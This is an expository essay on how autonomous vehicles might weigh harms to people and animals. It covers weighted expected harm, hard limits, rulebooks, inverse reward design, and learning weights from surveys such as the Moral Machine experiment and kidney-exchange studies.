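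Suppose the designer gives an injury to a person a weight of 1,000, the death of a dog 10 and the death of a squirrel 0.5. Braking hard has a 0.001 chance of injuring someone, so its expected harm to people is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. Swerving has a 0.02 chance, so its expected harm to people is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. Each option's total also includes the weight of any animal that dies.

| Encounter | Continue | Brake hard | Swerve | What the car does |
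|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dog, situation A | 10 | 1 | 20 | brakes |
| One squirrel, situation A | 0.5 | 1 | 20 | continues |
| One dog, situation B | 10 | 11 | 20 | continues |
| Three dogs, situation B | 30 | 31 | 20 | swerves |

The first two rows match the designer's original instructions. The third improves on the dog rule, which made the car brake pointlessly in situation B. The designer can also add cats with only one number, and any weight above 1 makes the car brake for a cat in situation A.

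The fourth row is a problem because the car swerves to save three dogs at a one-in-fifty risk of injuring a person, and nobody had considered three dogs. The arithmetic is correct. By choosing weights of 1,000 and 10, the designer made one injury as bad as the deaths of 100 dogs. A thousand of these swerves would save 3,000 dogs and injure about twenty people, or 150 dogs saved per injury, which is above the designer's rate of 100.

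A designer who finds this unacceptable could lower the dog's weight, but the first three rows don't determine how far, because their results are the same for any weight between 1 and 20. At a weight of 6, the car continues for three dogs and swerves for four. At 2, it swerves only for eleven or more. A designer who chose 10 because it is a round number would have decided the three-dog case without meaning to.

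The table also simplifies by treating each encounter as a single choice. In *The folly of trolleys*, Roff (2018) points out that a driverless car makes a series of decisions with incomplete information, so it might slow down before it has identified the shape ahead as a dog. Roff argues that puzzles about whom a car should kill distract from a more important moral question about what objectives and values engineers build into the system.

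### Checking what the numbers imply

In the Fortune article *The biggest ethical dilemma with driverless cars*, the computer scientist Buchanan (2015) described a scale that gives each human 20 points, a cat four, a dog two and a horse one. The car adds up the points for every person and animal it would hit on each route and takes the route with the lowest total. Five cats equal one person on this scale, so the car would hit one person rather than six cats.

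The value assigned to a human differs between versions of the article. Phys.org had carried it a day earlier as *The ethical dilemmas of the driverless car* (2015), also with 20. Both sites credit The Conversation, which published the original. A copy of The Conversation's *Of cats and cliffs* posted to a mailing list gives humans 10, as does the World Economic Forum's *Should we trust driverless cars to keep us out of danger?* (2015). At 10, three cats outweigh a person. Buchanan may have revised the figure after publication, but none of the versions explains the difference.

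Buchanan listed the scale as one of three options and did not recommend it, so it would be unfair to treat it as a serious design. It still shows how hard it is to see what a set of numbers implies. The scale leaves out probabilities, but if the designer combined it with those from the running example, the expected loss from swerving would be 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, and the car would swerve in situation B for a single dog. The horse's low score is also dangerous, because a car that had to hit either a horse or a dog would hit the horse. That collision is far more likely to kill the people in the car, whom the scale as described doesn't count.

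One useful check on a set of weights is to compare the trade-off it implies with something familiar. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) does this for published reward functions, the formulas that researchers use to score a car's driving in reinforcement learning. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 500 for a crash. A car that crashes every 500 kilometres then scores the same as one that stays parked, and a car that crashes less often scores better. Even under the most cautious function in the paper's comparison, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 would score better by driving than by staying parked.

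Designers have a reason to set such low penalties. A program that has only started to learn crashes constantly, and with a realistic penalty it might learn to stay parked. But a low penalty would have to rise as the driving improved. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the simplest design as a fixed, hand-set penalty for any collision and zero otherwise, which gives a near miss the same score as passing at a safe distance. The review found no safety standard that defines safety in a form designers could use for reward functions.

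### Priorities, thresholds and caps

A *fixed limit*, or hard constraint, is a rule that other considerations cannot override, whatever their weights. The designer could add one to stop the car from swerving for three dogs.

The strictest limit gives people absolute priority, so the car considers animals only when two actions are equally safe for people. The car then never swerves for dogs, however many there are, but it never brakes for them either, as with the principle "Never add to the risk to people". Applied consistently, this priority would keep the car parked, because every journey puts somebody at some risk. The economist John Harsanyi made a similar objection to the *maximin* rule, under which people choose the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* explains that people who followed this rule would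 never go outside or take public transport.

The designer could instead have the car ignore any risk to people that is below a limit, such as 0.005. The car now brakes for dogs again, because it treats braking as harmless, but it also brakes for squirrels and anything else with a weight above zero. A thousand hard stops still injure one person on average, even though the car ignored the risk every time. The result also depends on how the software divides up the driving. It would ignore the risk from two manoeuvres at 0.004 each, but count the risk from a single manoeuvre at 0.008.

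It works better to count small risks at their full weight and use the threshold only to forbid larger ones. The risk from braking then counts as 1, as before, so the car brakes for dogs but not for squirrels. Swerving in situation B is forbidden however many dogs there are. Hard stops still injure people occasionally, but the car brakes hard only for animals whose assigned weight justifies the risk.

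This version gives every verdict the designer wanted, but it treats nearly identical cases very differently. The car would swerve for one dog at a risk of 0.0049 and let a hundred dogs die at 0.0051. The limit also needs an exception for cases where people are in danger whatever the car does. If a child is in the road, the car should swerve even at a risk of 0.02 to somebody else, and a limit that prevented this would be disastrous.

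Another repair is to cap the total weight of the animals at 15, so that no number of dogs can outweigh the 20 points for swerving. But two dogs already reach the cap, so if a car has to hit either two dogs or twenty, both choices score the same. The designer could avoid this tie with a smoother formula, such as 15*n*/(*n* + 0.5) for *n* dogs, which gives 10 for one dog, 12 for two and about 14.6 for twenty. The car would then hit two dogs rather than twenty, but the other eighteen would add only about 2.6 points, roughly a quarter of the weight of a single dog on its own.

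A cap on total harm to people would limit the combined risk from the thousand stops. For example, a company could allow its fleet one expected injury a year from braking for animals. If the fleet reached that limit with its thousandth stop in October, its cars would not brake for animals again until January. The company could spread the allowance over the year by making the cars brake less readily, but that means adjusting the weights again.

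### The German rules and the duty of care

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and others to write ethical guidelines for driverless cars. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) wrote that when a dangerous situation is unavoidable, cars must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. If injury to people "can be ruled out", it wrote, protecting highly developed animals should always take priority over preventing simple property damage.

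These rules forbid the swerve for three dogs, but it is less clear whether they allow braking. Taken literally, they do not, because nobody can ever rule out an injury from a hard stop. The Commission probably did not mean this, because it accepts that driverless cars will always carry some risk. But it gives no figure for how small the risk to people must be before a dog counts. It also does not list which animals are highly developed, so a designer would still have to decide about foxes and rabbits.

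The Commission knew that its priority for people over property could have bad results. A car that avoids injuring one person by hitting a road tanker might cause an oil spill, and other damage to property could cut off a whole city's electricity. It adopted the priority anyway because it judged that a workable rule that reduces accidents in most cases is better than a more refined one that nobody can yet build. This is a reasonable defence of an over-inclusive rule, as long as someone keeps looking for cases where the rule fails.

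Among people, the Commission prohibits any distinction by age, sex or physical condition, which rules out another of Buchanan's options, minimising injuries to children. The Commission also refuses to let a car sacrifice one person to save several. But it thinks programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable if this lowers the risk to every road user equally. It compares this to vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be harmed. The argument doesn't extend to braking for dogs, which slightly raises the risk to people, so someone who wants the car to brake has to argue that saving dogs justifies the added risk.

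Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer who developed his approach with Ford, objects to having cars compare people's lives at all. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he bases his alternative on the *duty of care*, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. A car should obey traffic law unless it must break the law to avoid a collision. If a cyclist runs a red light, the car must do everything physically possible to avoid the cyclist without endangering anyone else. It may cross a double yellow line if the other lane is empty, but it may not swerve into a driver who has done nothing wrong, even if that would reduce the expected harm. Gerdes also doubts that a car could calculate expected harm reliably in the time available.

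Under this approach, the car may not swerve into other traffic, no matter how many dogs that would save. Its implications for braking are less clear. Gerdes discusses duties to other road users, and a dog hardly counts as one. A designer could limit the weights for animals to choosing among actions that respect the car's duties to everyone on the road. Whether a hard stop respects those duties would probably depend on who is behind the car and how close they are.

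The duty itself also needs interpreting. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) turns it into a mathematical model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which fixes what a car may assume about other road users. A car that prepared for the worst everyone else might do could not drive at all, and an overly defensive one would confuse other drivers and block traffic. Gerdes adds that the car will still do something in an unavoidable collision, even if the designers of such a model don't plan for one.

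### Rulebooks

Priorities can also apply to a longer list of aims. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that the driverless-car company nuTonomy used on its cars. Each rule in a *rulebook* measures how badly an outcome violates a requirement, such as keeping clear of pedestrians or staying in lane. The designer puts the rules in order of priority, and this order ranks the possible outcomes.

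The order need not be complete. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains that two rules can be ranked one above the other, equivalent, or incomparable, meaning the designer has not ranked them against each other. Suppose "Do not hit dogs" and "Do not damage parked cars" are incomparable. If one path hits a dog and another scrapes a parked car, the rulebook doesn't rank the paths, and something else has to settle the choice. This at least makes the undecided cases visible, whereas a set of weights always produces an answer.

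The order has to be consistent, so if rule A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C. If engineers rank three rules in a circle, as they might when adding patches, all three are treated as equivalent. The engineers can detect this conflict before a car encounters it on the road, but they still have to resolve it.

Rulebooks have the same main problem as strict priority if "Do not endanger people" comes first and counts every risk. The designer could define the rule so that risks below some level don't violate it, but that level is again a threshold. *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (2024) applies ranked principles to a case where a car carrying passengers encounters a dog. It ranks the safety of people's lives first but gives two of the other principles equal rank, so priorities alone cannot settle a conflict between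 those two.

### A planner with a limit and weights

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) combines a limit with weights in working software. At each step, the software generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each one poses to every road user. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate uses American crash data and depends on speed, mass, the angle and point of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. It deliberately leaves out age and sex.

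The limit is a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed it, the car stays behind. If every path exceeds it, the program ignores comfort and journey time and minimises risk, which would allow the car to swerve for a child. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that some risk has to be acceptable, because a robot allowed no risk may not move at all, which engineers call the freezing robot problem.

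Among the acceptable paths, the program picks the one with the lowest total cost for risk, comfort and journey time. The risk part is

*J*(risk) = *w*(B)*J*(B) + *w*(E)*J*(E) + *w*(M)*J*(M) − *w*(B)*J*(R)

Here *J*(B) is the average risk across all road users, *J*(E) is the average difference in risk between any two of them, and *J*(M) reflects the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. *J*(R) makes the program count a risk less when it falls on the people responsible for it, for example because they broke a traffic rule. The *w* terms are the weights.

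Suppose one path exposes the car's passenger to a risk of 0.001 and a cyclist to 0.005, and another exposes them to 0.003 and 0.004. The first path has the lower average risk, 0.003 against 0.0035, but the difference between their risks is 0.004 on the first path and 0.001 on the second. If both weights are 1 and nothing else differs, the totals are 0.007 and 0.0045, so the program chooses the second path, which lowers the cyclist's risk and raises the passenger's.

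Geisslinger and colleagues ran the program with equal weights in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. They compared it with a "selfish" version that considered only the risk to its own car and a standard version that ignored risk. Judged by the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the weighted program exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less risk than the selfish one did, and its own car to similar or slightly higher risk.

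The simulated accidents gave less clear results. Total harm to other road users was about the same with the weighted program as with the selfish one, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to errors in the risk estimates and the small number of accidents. The researchers also left out the responsibility term because the other road users in the simulation never reacted to the car. That term could go badly wrong in unusual cases. A pedestrian who runs into the road to escape an attacker breaks the same traffic rule as a careless one, and the program would give less weight to either pedestrian's risk.

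The program needs values for its weights and its limit, but Geisslinger and colleagues do not propose any because they think society should choose them. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) modifies the program to better predict other road users' movements, which improves the probabilities but doesn't help anyone choose the weights.

The harm scale assigns 0 to a collision that hurts no human, so an animal's death adds nothing to the cost of risk. If someone gave dogs a weight, the maximum acceptable risk could stop the car from swerving to avoid three of them, but only if that maximum were lower than the risk of swerving.

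### Combining logic with learning

A limit on risk depends on a good estimate of it, which usually comes from a learned model. Some researchers therefore have people write the principles and use a learning program to supply the facts.

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, express ethical principles in formal logic and derive from them a *test proposition* for each action a machine might take. The action is ethical only if the proposition is true, and a learning program estimates whether it is. For example, if a principle forbids seriously endangering bystanders, the test proposition for swerving might be "Nobody in the next lane would be in serious danger." The program can learn to estimate whether that is true from data, without learning any ethics.

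Kim and colleagues want this division because facts about what people do or prefer don't establish what anyone ought to do. They object for the same reason to hybrids in which written rules restrict what a machine may learn but the machine learns its other values from people's behaviour. If they are right, a fixed limit can have a good justification while the learned weights inside it have none. But their approach needs principles precise enough to yield test propositions, and words such as "serious" still need definite meanings.

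The pluralist model similarly uses explicit rules to make decisions and machine learning to calculate the quantities those rules need, but it includes several decision procedures because people disagree about which moral theory is correct. These procedures can give different answers, so someone still has to decide which one applies. With three dogs in situation B, for example, minimising expected harm makes the car swerve. Maximin, which selects the option with the least bad worst outcome, makes it continue, because an injured person is worse than three dead dogs.

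Neither hybrid protects against a bad estimate. If the learned model estimates the risk of a swerve at 0.004 when it is really 0.02, a limit of 0.005 allows the swerve.

### More assertive driving at Waymo

Most guidelines on the ethics of driverless cars concern emergencies. According to *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), they do not cover all the ethically difficult situations in everyday driving. Everyday driving also involves weighing safety against progress, and a company can change that balance after its cars are on the road.

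Waymo seems to have done this in San Francisco. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley (*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, 2025) that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" because overly passive cars disrupt traffic. He also said that road rules can conflict. A driver shouldn't cross a double yellow line but also shouldn't obstruct traffic, so Waymo's cars now cross the line to get around a stopped delivery truck.

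People in the city noticed other changes. One man said a car started accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front. In September 2025, police in nearby San Bruno stopped a Waymo car for making an illegal U-turn. A separate report, WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*, describes a Waymo car creeping forward at a crosswalk before a pedestrian had finished crossing.

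One might expect this if Waymo had given more weight to making progress. Unlike a patch for delivery trucks, a change to that weight would affect every encounter in which the car balances progress against caution, including those with pedestrians. But Waymo has not said how it made its cars drive more assertively. It may have written new rules or retrained its models. Ludwick would not comment on particular incidents. Bindley mentions KitKat's death alongside the assertive driving, but the evidence suggests that the car failed to detect the cat.

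The more assertive cars may still be safer than human drivers. Waymo reported 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse, over 100 million driverless miles in five cities. But this overall comparison doesn't show whether the change made the cars more or less safe.

Waymo has since had trouble with cases where normal road rules don't apply. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Waymo then recalled its cars over problems with closed freeway lanes and manually controlled junctions. The incidents may have nothing to do with assertiveness, since even a very cautious car has to recognise that a police officer's instructions override a green light.

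### Treating weights as evidence

All these methods take the designer's numbers literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a machine should instead treat those numbers as evidence of what the designer wanted in the cases the designer had in mind. The machine then has reason to be unsure about other cases.

In their example, a designer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to travel on dirt instead of grass where possible. She gives weights to those kinds of terrain and tests the robot on maps that contain nothing else. Later the robot comes across lava, which Alice never thought about. If the robot follows her weights literally, it may drive straight into the lava.

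Let *v* be the weights Alice wrote and *M* the maps she had in mind. The probability that she really wanted some other set of weights *w* is

*P*(*w* | *v*, *M*) ∝ *P*(*w*) × exp(*β* *w*·*f*) / *Z*(*w*)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". *P*(*w*) is how plausible *w* was before Alice wrote anything. The list *f* describes how the robot behaves on Alice's maps if it follows *v*, for example how much grass it crosses on average, and *w*·*f* is this behaviour's score under *w*. *β* reflects how good a designer Alice is. *Z*(*w*) adds up exp(*β* *w*·*f*) over every set of weights Alice could have written, using the behaviour each set would produce. This keeps *w* from becoming more plausible just because it gives all behaviour a high score.

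A set of weights *w* is plausible if the behaviour that Alice's weights produce on her maps also scores highly under *w*. Those maps contain no lava, so the weight on lava doesn't affect the result, and plausible sets of weights can treat lava as harmless or terrible. The robot samples many plausible sets and picks the path whose lowest score across them is highest, which takes it around the lava.

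In simulations, this robot reliably avoided lava when its sensors could identify each kind of terrain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then removed the lava sensor and gave the robot 50 raw measurements per square instead. It still mostly avoided lava, because the measurements from lava squares were unfamiliar. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, since the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. A car whose classifier labels a cat as a squirrel would have the same problem.

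The approach partly suits the dog example. The designer gave a dog a weight of 10, but any weight between 1 and 20 would have produced the same behaviour in the cases the designer considered. A car that took this range into account could infer that the designer's judgments in those cases don't determine what it should do about three dogs.

Deciding what to do about it is harder. Suppose the car fixes the weight of a human injury at 1,000 and lets the dog's weight vary from 1 to 20. In the worst case, the weighted harm is 3 × 20 = 60 for continuing and 20 for swerving, so the cautious choice is to swerve. But only the ratios between weights matter, so the car could equally fix the dog's weight at 10 and let the human weight vary from 500 to 10,000. The weighted harm is then 30 for continuing and up to 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 for swerving, so the cautious choice is to continue. The robot could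 drive around the lava, but the car has no option that is safe under both ways of setting the weights.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a related problem. Their robot's choices depended on which situation it treated as the zero point for rewards, and they had to choose one by comparing several in simulation. They also acknowledge that caution has a drawback, because the robot avoids good surprises, "like a giant pot of gold", as well as bad ones. A similarly cautious car might brake hard for every unfamiliar object, including harmless ones. The method also assumes that the true weights are among those the robot considers and that the designer makes no systematic mistakes. A designer who forgot that animals matter would break the second assumption.

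They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be more useful than caution alone, and later work did this. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) has the system ask the designer to choose between possible reward functions and use the answers to narrow down what the designer wants. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) has the system ask such questions about batches of new environments and act cautiously while it is still learning.

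The designer can narrow the range for a dog's weight by deciding whether the car should swerve for three dogs in situation B. If it should not, the weight must be below 20/3, or about 6.7, when a human injury counts for 1,000. That reduces the range from 1–20 to 1–6.7, but it still doesn't determine whether the car should swerve for four dogs.

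## Learning weights from human judgments

A designer who can't decide how much a dog's life should weigh can ask other people. Few could say whether a dog should count for 6 or 10 when an injury to a person counts for 1,000, but most can say which of two animals they would spare. Given enough of these choices, a program can infer weights that would produce them.

### From choices to weights

The usual tool is the *logistic model*, which statisticians also call the Bradley-Terry model when people choose between pairs. Each animal has a score *s*, the sum of the weights of its features. The model assumes that the probability of a respondent sparing animal A over animal B is

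*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*(A) − *s*(B))))

If two animals have the same score, the probability is 50%. Rearranging the formula gives the difference between any two animals' scores as ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)), the natural logarithm of the odds. The program looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

Suppose 80% of respondents would spare a dog over a squirrel. The odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the dog's score is higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. But the dog is larger than the squirrel and is also a pet, so the answers determine only the sum of the weights for those two features. Any two weights that add up to ln 4 fit the answers perfectly.

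| Weight for "large" | Weight for "pet" | Share sparing a fox over a squirrel | Share sparing a pet rabbit over a squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.69 | 0.69 | 67% | 67% |
| 0 | 1.39 | 50% | 80% |

If neither weight is negative, the predicted share for the fox can be anywhere from 50% to 80%, and so can the share for the rabbit. This ambiguity is also why several principles could fit the same two verdicts. Asking ten million people to compare a dog with a squirrel would measure the sum of the weights more exactly, but the split between them would be just as uncertain.

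The program may still give a definite answer. Many programs add a small penalty for large weights to keep their estimates stable, and this penalty is smallest when the total is split evenly. The program would then report a weight of about 0.69 for each feature and a prediction of about 67% for the fox, even though nobody had answered a question about a fox.

One more comparison would determine how the total divides between the two weights. If 60% of people spare a fox over a squirrel, the weight for "large" is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. That leaves 0.98 for "pet", which predicts that 73% would spare the rabbit over the squirrel. Comparing the dog with the fox would also work, because only the dog is a pet. So would comparing the dog with the rabbit, because they differ only in size.

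Comparing both the fox and the rabbit with the squirrel would be better, because it also tests whether the weights add up. The model predicts that the odds for the dog equal the odds for the fox times the odds for the rabbit. If 75% of people spare the fox and 75% spare the rabbit, the odds are 3 in each case, so the odds for the dog should be 9, meaning 90% of people spare it. If only 80% do, the weights don't simply add.

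### The Moral Machine

The largest survey of this kind is a website that asks visitors what a driverless car with failed brakes should do. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from visitors in 233 countries and territories. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, has complained about the effort people spend on rare dilemmas.

In each dilemma, the car kills one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Each group has one to five characters from 20 types, including a girl, a male doctor, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The 13 dilemmas in a session vary nine factors, such as age, sex, the number of characters, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally.

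The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 49 percentage points higher than for old ones, averaged over the other features of the dilemmas. The researchers also compared each type of character with one ordinary adult, and respondents were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a girl than the adult. They were least likely to spare the cat, followed by the criminal and then the dog, although this ranking doesn't come from comparing those three directly.

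The researchers found three clusters among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. Respondents in the Southern cluster, which includes Latin America and some countries with French influence, had a much weaker preference for humans over pets than those in the Western and Eastern clusters.

The survey gives the designer of the dog rule no basis for deciding how much a fox should count, because its only animals are a dog and a cat. The researchers describe the comparison as one between humans and pets. Since every animal in the data is a pet, even 40 million decisions can't separate the weight given to being an animal from the weight given to being a pet.

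The survey also told respondents exactly who would die. Awad and colleagues admit that such certainty is unrealistic, but they needed it to keep the project manageable. The answers therefore don't show how many people would accept a one-in-fifty risk of injuring someone to save a dog.

### A model for every voter

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used Moral Machine data to build a system that chooses between outcomes. They fitted a separate set of weights to each of 1,303,778 people, using a bell-curve model that behaves much like the logistic one. They then averaged the weights, and the system picks the outcome that scores highest under the average.

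They call this voting because they proved that, in their model, the outcome with the highest average score also wins, or at least ties for first place, under most common voting rules. The car therefore doesn't have to simulate an election among a million voters in the second before a crash. They intended the system only for cases where the car cannot avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it.

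The averaged model agreed with the individual models in 98.2% of choices between two outcomes and 95.1% of choices among ten. These figures test the averaging, not how often the system agrees with actual people, which the researchers say they had no way to measure for the whole group. Each person had made about 14 choices, while each model had 23 weights, so most individual models must have had the same kind of ambiguity as in the case of the dog and the squirrel. In simulations with ten features, 30 choices per voter gave the right winner 84.3% of the time, and 100 choices gave it 92.4%.

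The researchers expected averaging to cancel out much of the error. That is reasonable for random mistakes, but not for mistakes that most people share. Averaging also gives more influence to people who answer consistently, because consistent answers produce larger weights.

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) offers a better way to estimate a person's weights from a short session. Its logistic model assumes that the weights of people in a group, such as a country, vary around a shared average. It starts with an estimate based on everyone else's answers, then adjusts it using the person's own 13. The researchers trained the model on each person's first eight answers and tested it on the other five. It predicted better than versions that ignored either the group or the differences between individuals.

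They also replaced the 20 character types with more abstract features, so that a female doctor counts as both female and a doctor. This lets the model learn from fewer answers and apply the weights to characters it has never seen. But "non-human" is one of the features, and the model can learn its weight only from dogs and cats. A fox added later would presumably get the weight people had given to pets.

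The data may omit some of what matters. A respondent who sees a picture of a dog may imagine a child waiting for it at home. The program records only "dog", so its weight for dogs includes the respondent's concern for the child, and a car using that weight would apply it to strays too. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of features is contentious, since the data include sex and profession but leave out probabilities and degrees of harm. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) still uses these data, fitting 24 weights for each of 137 countries and treating each country as one voter.

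### Kidney exchanges and the size of a weight

A kidney exchange helps patients who have a willing but incompatible donor. Two such patients can swap donors, and longer cycles are possible. A program searches for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and several sets often tie.

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used public judgments to break those ties. They first asked 100 people which facts about patients should and should not count, and kept the three most popular answers: age, health behaviour such as drinking, and general health. Another 289 people then compared eight invented patients in all 28 possible pairs. They chose the young, healthy patient who rarely drank in 94.0% of that patient's comparisons, and the old, heavy-drinking patient with a history of skin cancer in 6.4%.

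The researchers tested the resulting scores in 20 simulations, each covering five years. About 61.7% of patients found a match whether or not the scores were used, but the scores changed which patients did. The most favoured type of patient matched nearly twice as often as the least favoured. The scores mostly affected patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type.

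The favourite's score was 1, and the runner-up's was 0.236. These scores measure only how reliably people choose one patient over the other, so they don't show that saving the first patient is about four times as important. Noothigattu and colleagues criticise the kidney study for using such scores as social values. They point out that if 90% of people prefer to save a young patient over an old one, it doesn't follow that the young patient's life is worth nine times as much. Likewise, if everybody thought a dog's life slightly more valuable than a squirrel's, everybody would spare the dog and the odds would be infinite.

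Freedman and colleagues had similar doubts and tested whether the size of the scores mattered. When they replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, the program matched almost the same proportions of each type of patient. They also refused to use the scores to decide between different numbers of patients, because nobody in the survey had compared groups.

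These precautions work for breaking ties, which depends mostly on the order of the patients. A car that multiplies weights by probabilities also needs the sizes of the weights to be right. The designer could find them by varying the numbers in the question until respondents split evenly. For example, suppose half of them would swerve in situation B for seven dogs. If an injury to a person counts for 1,000, the risk from swerving counts for 20, so each dog has a weight of 20/7, or about 2.9. This is the middle respondent's weight for a dog, and the designer would still have to decide whether to use it.

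### Whether the weights add up

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, tested additive weights on about 12.5 million Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They fitted their models to 80% of the decisions and tested them on the rest.

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Every character counts the same | 57.1% |
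| One weight for humans and one for animals | 63.0% |
| A separate weight for each type of character | 73.2% |
| The same, plus weights for swerving and jaywalking | 76.3% |
| Neural network, free to combine features in any way | 77.4% |

The fourth model is almost as accurate as the neural network overall, but it does very badly in some cases. In one, a dog is crossing legally while the car heads for a male doctor who is jaywalking. The model predicted that 69% of people would save the dog, but only 31% did. It had learned one penalty for jaywalking and another for making the car swerve, and together they outweighed the difference between a doctor and a dog. People apparently cared much less about jaywalking and swerving when choosing between a human and an animal. A car using the model's weights would have killed the doctor, though more than two-thirds of respondents chose to save him.

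The researchers fixed this by adding features for the type of dilemma, such as human against animal or old against young. Accuracy rose to 77.1%. But the new model favoured humans too strongly when all of them were criminals, so the researchers planned to add a feature for that too. Adding features this way is much like adding patches, although the researchers can use the neural network to find where the next one is needed. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) develops the same method.

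The neural network beat the simpler models only when it had more than about 100,000 decisions to learn from. With only as much data as a typical laboratory experiment collects, additive weights predicted very well. A designer who surveyed a few hundred people would probably never notice the problem with the doctor and the dog.

Interviews suggest that many people don't add up weights. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, asked 20 Americans to explain whom they would give a kidney to. Ten of them used thresholds or otherwise transformed the facts. For example, some people care whether a patient has any dependants but not how many. In the driving case, someone might treat every animal bigger than a cat as equally worth braking for. A weight per kilogram would misrepresent this view, because it would count a 40-kilogram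 dog twice as much as a 20-kilogram one.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) offer a compromise in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*. Their program learns how a person simplifies each feature, for instance by ignoring it or applying a threshold, then combines the results with a fixed rule, such as a logistic one. On kidney decisions, it predicted people's choices at least as well as earlier models. It also shows the simplifications it has attributed to a person, who can then say whether they are right.

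### Judgments that change

These methods assume that people would give the same answers next week. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) questioned this assumption in studies with fewer than 50 participants. In a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues analysed the answers of 404 people who compared kidney patients in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of these came up twice in every session.

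When asked the same question repeatedly, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the question. They were least consistent when each patient had several points in their favour. Models of people with the least stable answers had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher than models of people with the most stable answers, and some of those models also became less accurate over time.

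Inconsistent answers also distort the weights. Suppose 80% of people really prefer the dog to the squirrel, but one answer in ten is reversed because the person was tired or distracted. The survey will then show 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% for the dog, which lowers the difference in score from 1.39 to about 1.05. The program would therefore underestimate how much people care about the difference between the two animals.

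Some changes may be improvements. Many participants relied on fewer facts in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the designer should use their later answers. But they may have been saving effort, in which case the earlier answers are better. Keswani and colleagues could not tell from the choices alone which explanation was right, and recommend asking people for their reasons.

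### When people want equal treatment

The Moral Machine has no option for treating both groups alike. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this omission produced some of the experiment's results. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how driverless cars should be programmed. When participants had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women, but when they could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did. Large majorities also wanted cars to ignore age, fitness and social status.

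The Moral Machine team replied that the wording had made the third option more attractive. The first two options mentioned killing one group to save the other, whereas the third said only that the car should treat their lives equally. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this objection and run a second study with a less attractive third option. Most people still wanted the car to ignore sex (92.6%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who were obeying the law.

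The team also had unpublished data from 585,531 Moral Machine users who had set sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with equal treatment at the midpoint. The preferences for humans, for more lives, for the young and for lawful pedestrians all remained strong. For sex and fitness, the most common setting was equal treatment. The slider settings clearly conflicted with the dilemma choices only on social status, where users had tended to save high-status characters but set the slider to equal treatment. Each slider started at an estimate based on the user's earlier choices, which may have influenced where people left it, although nearly everyone moved at least one.

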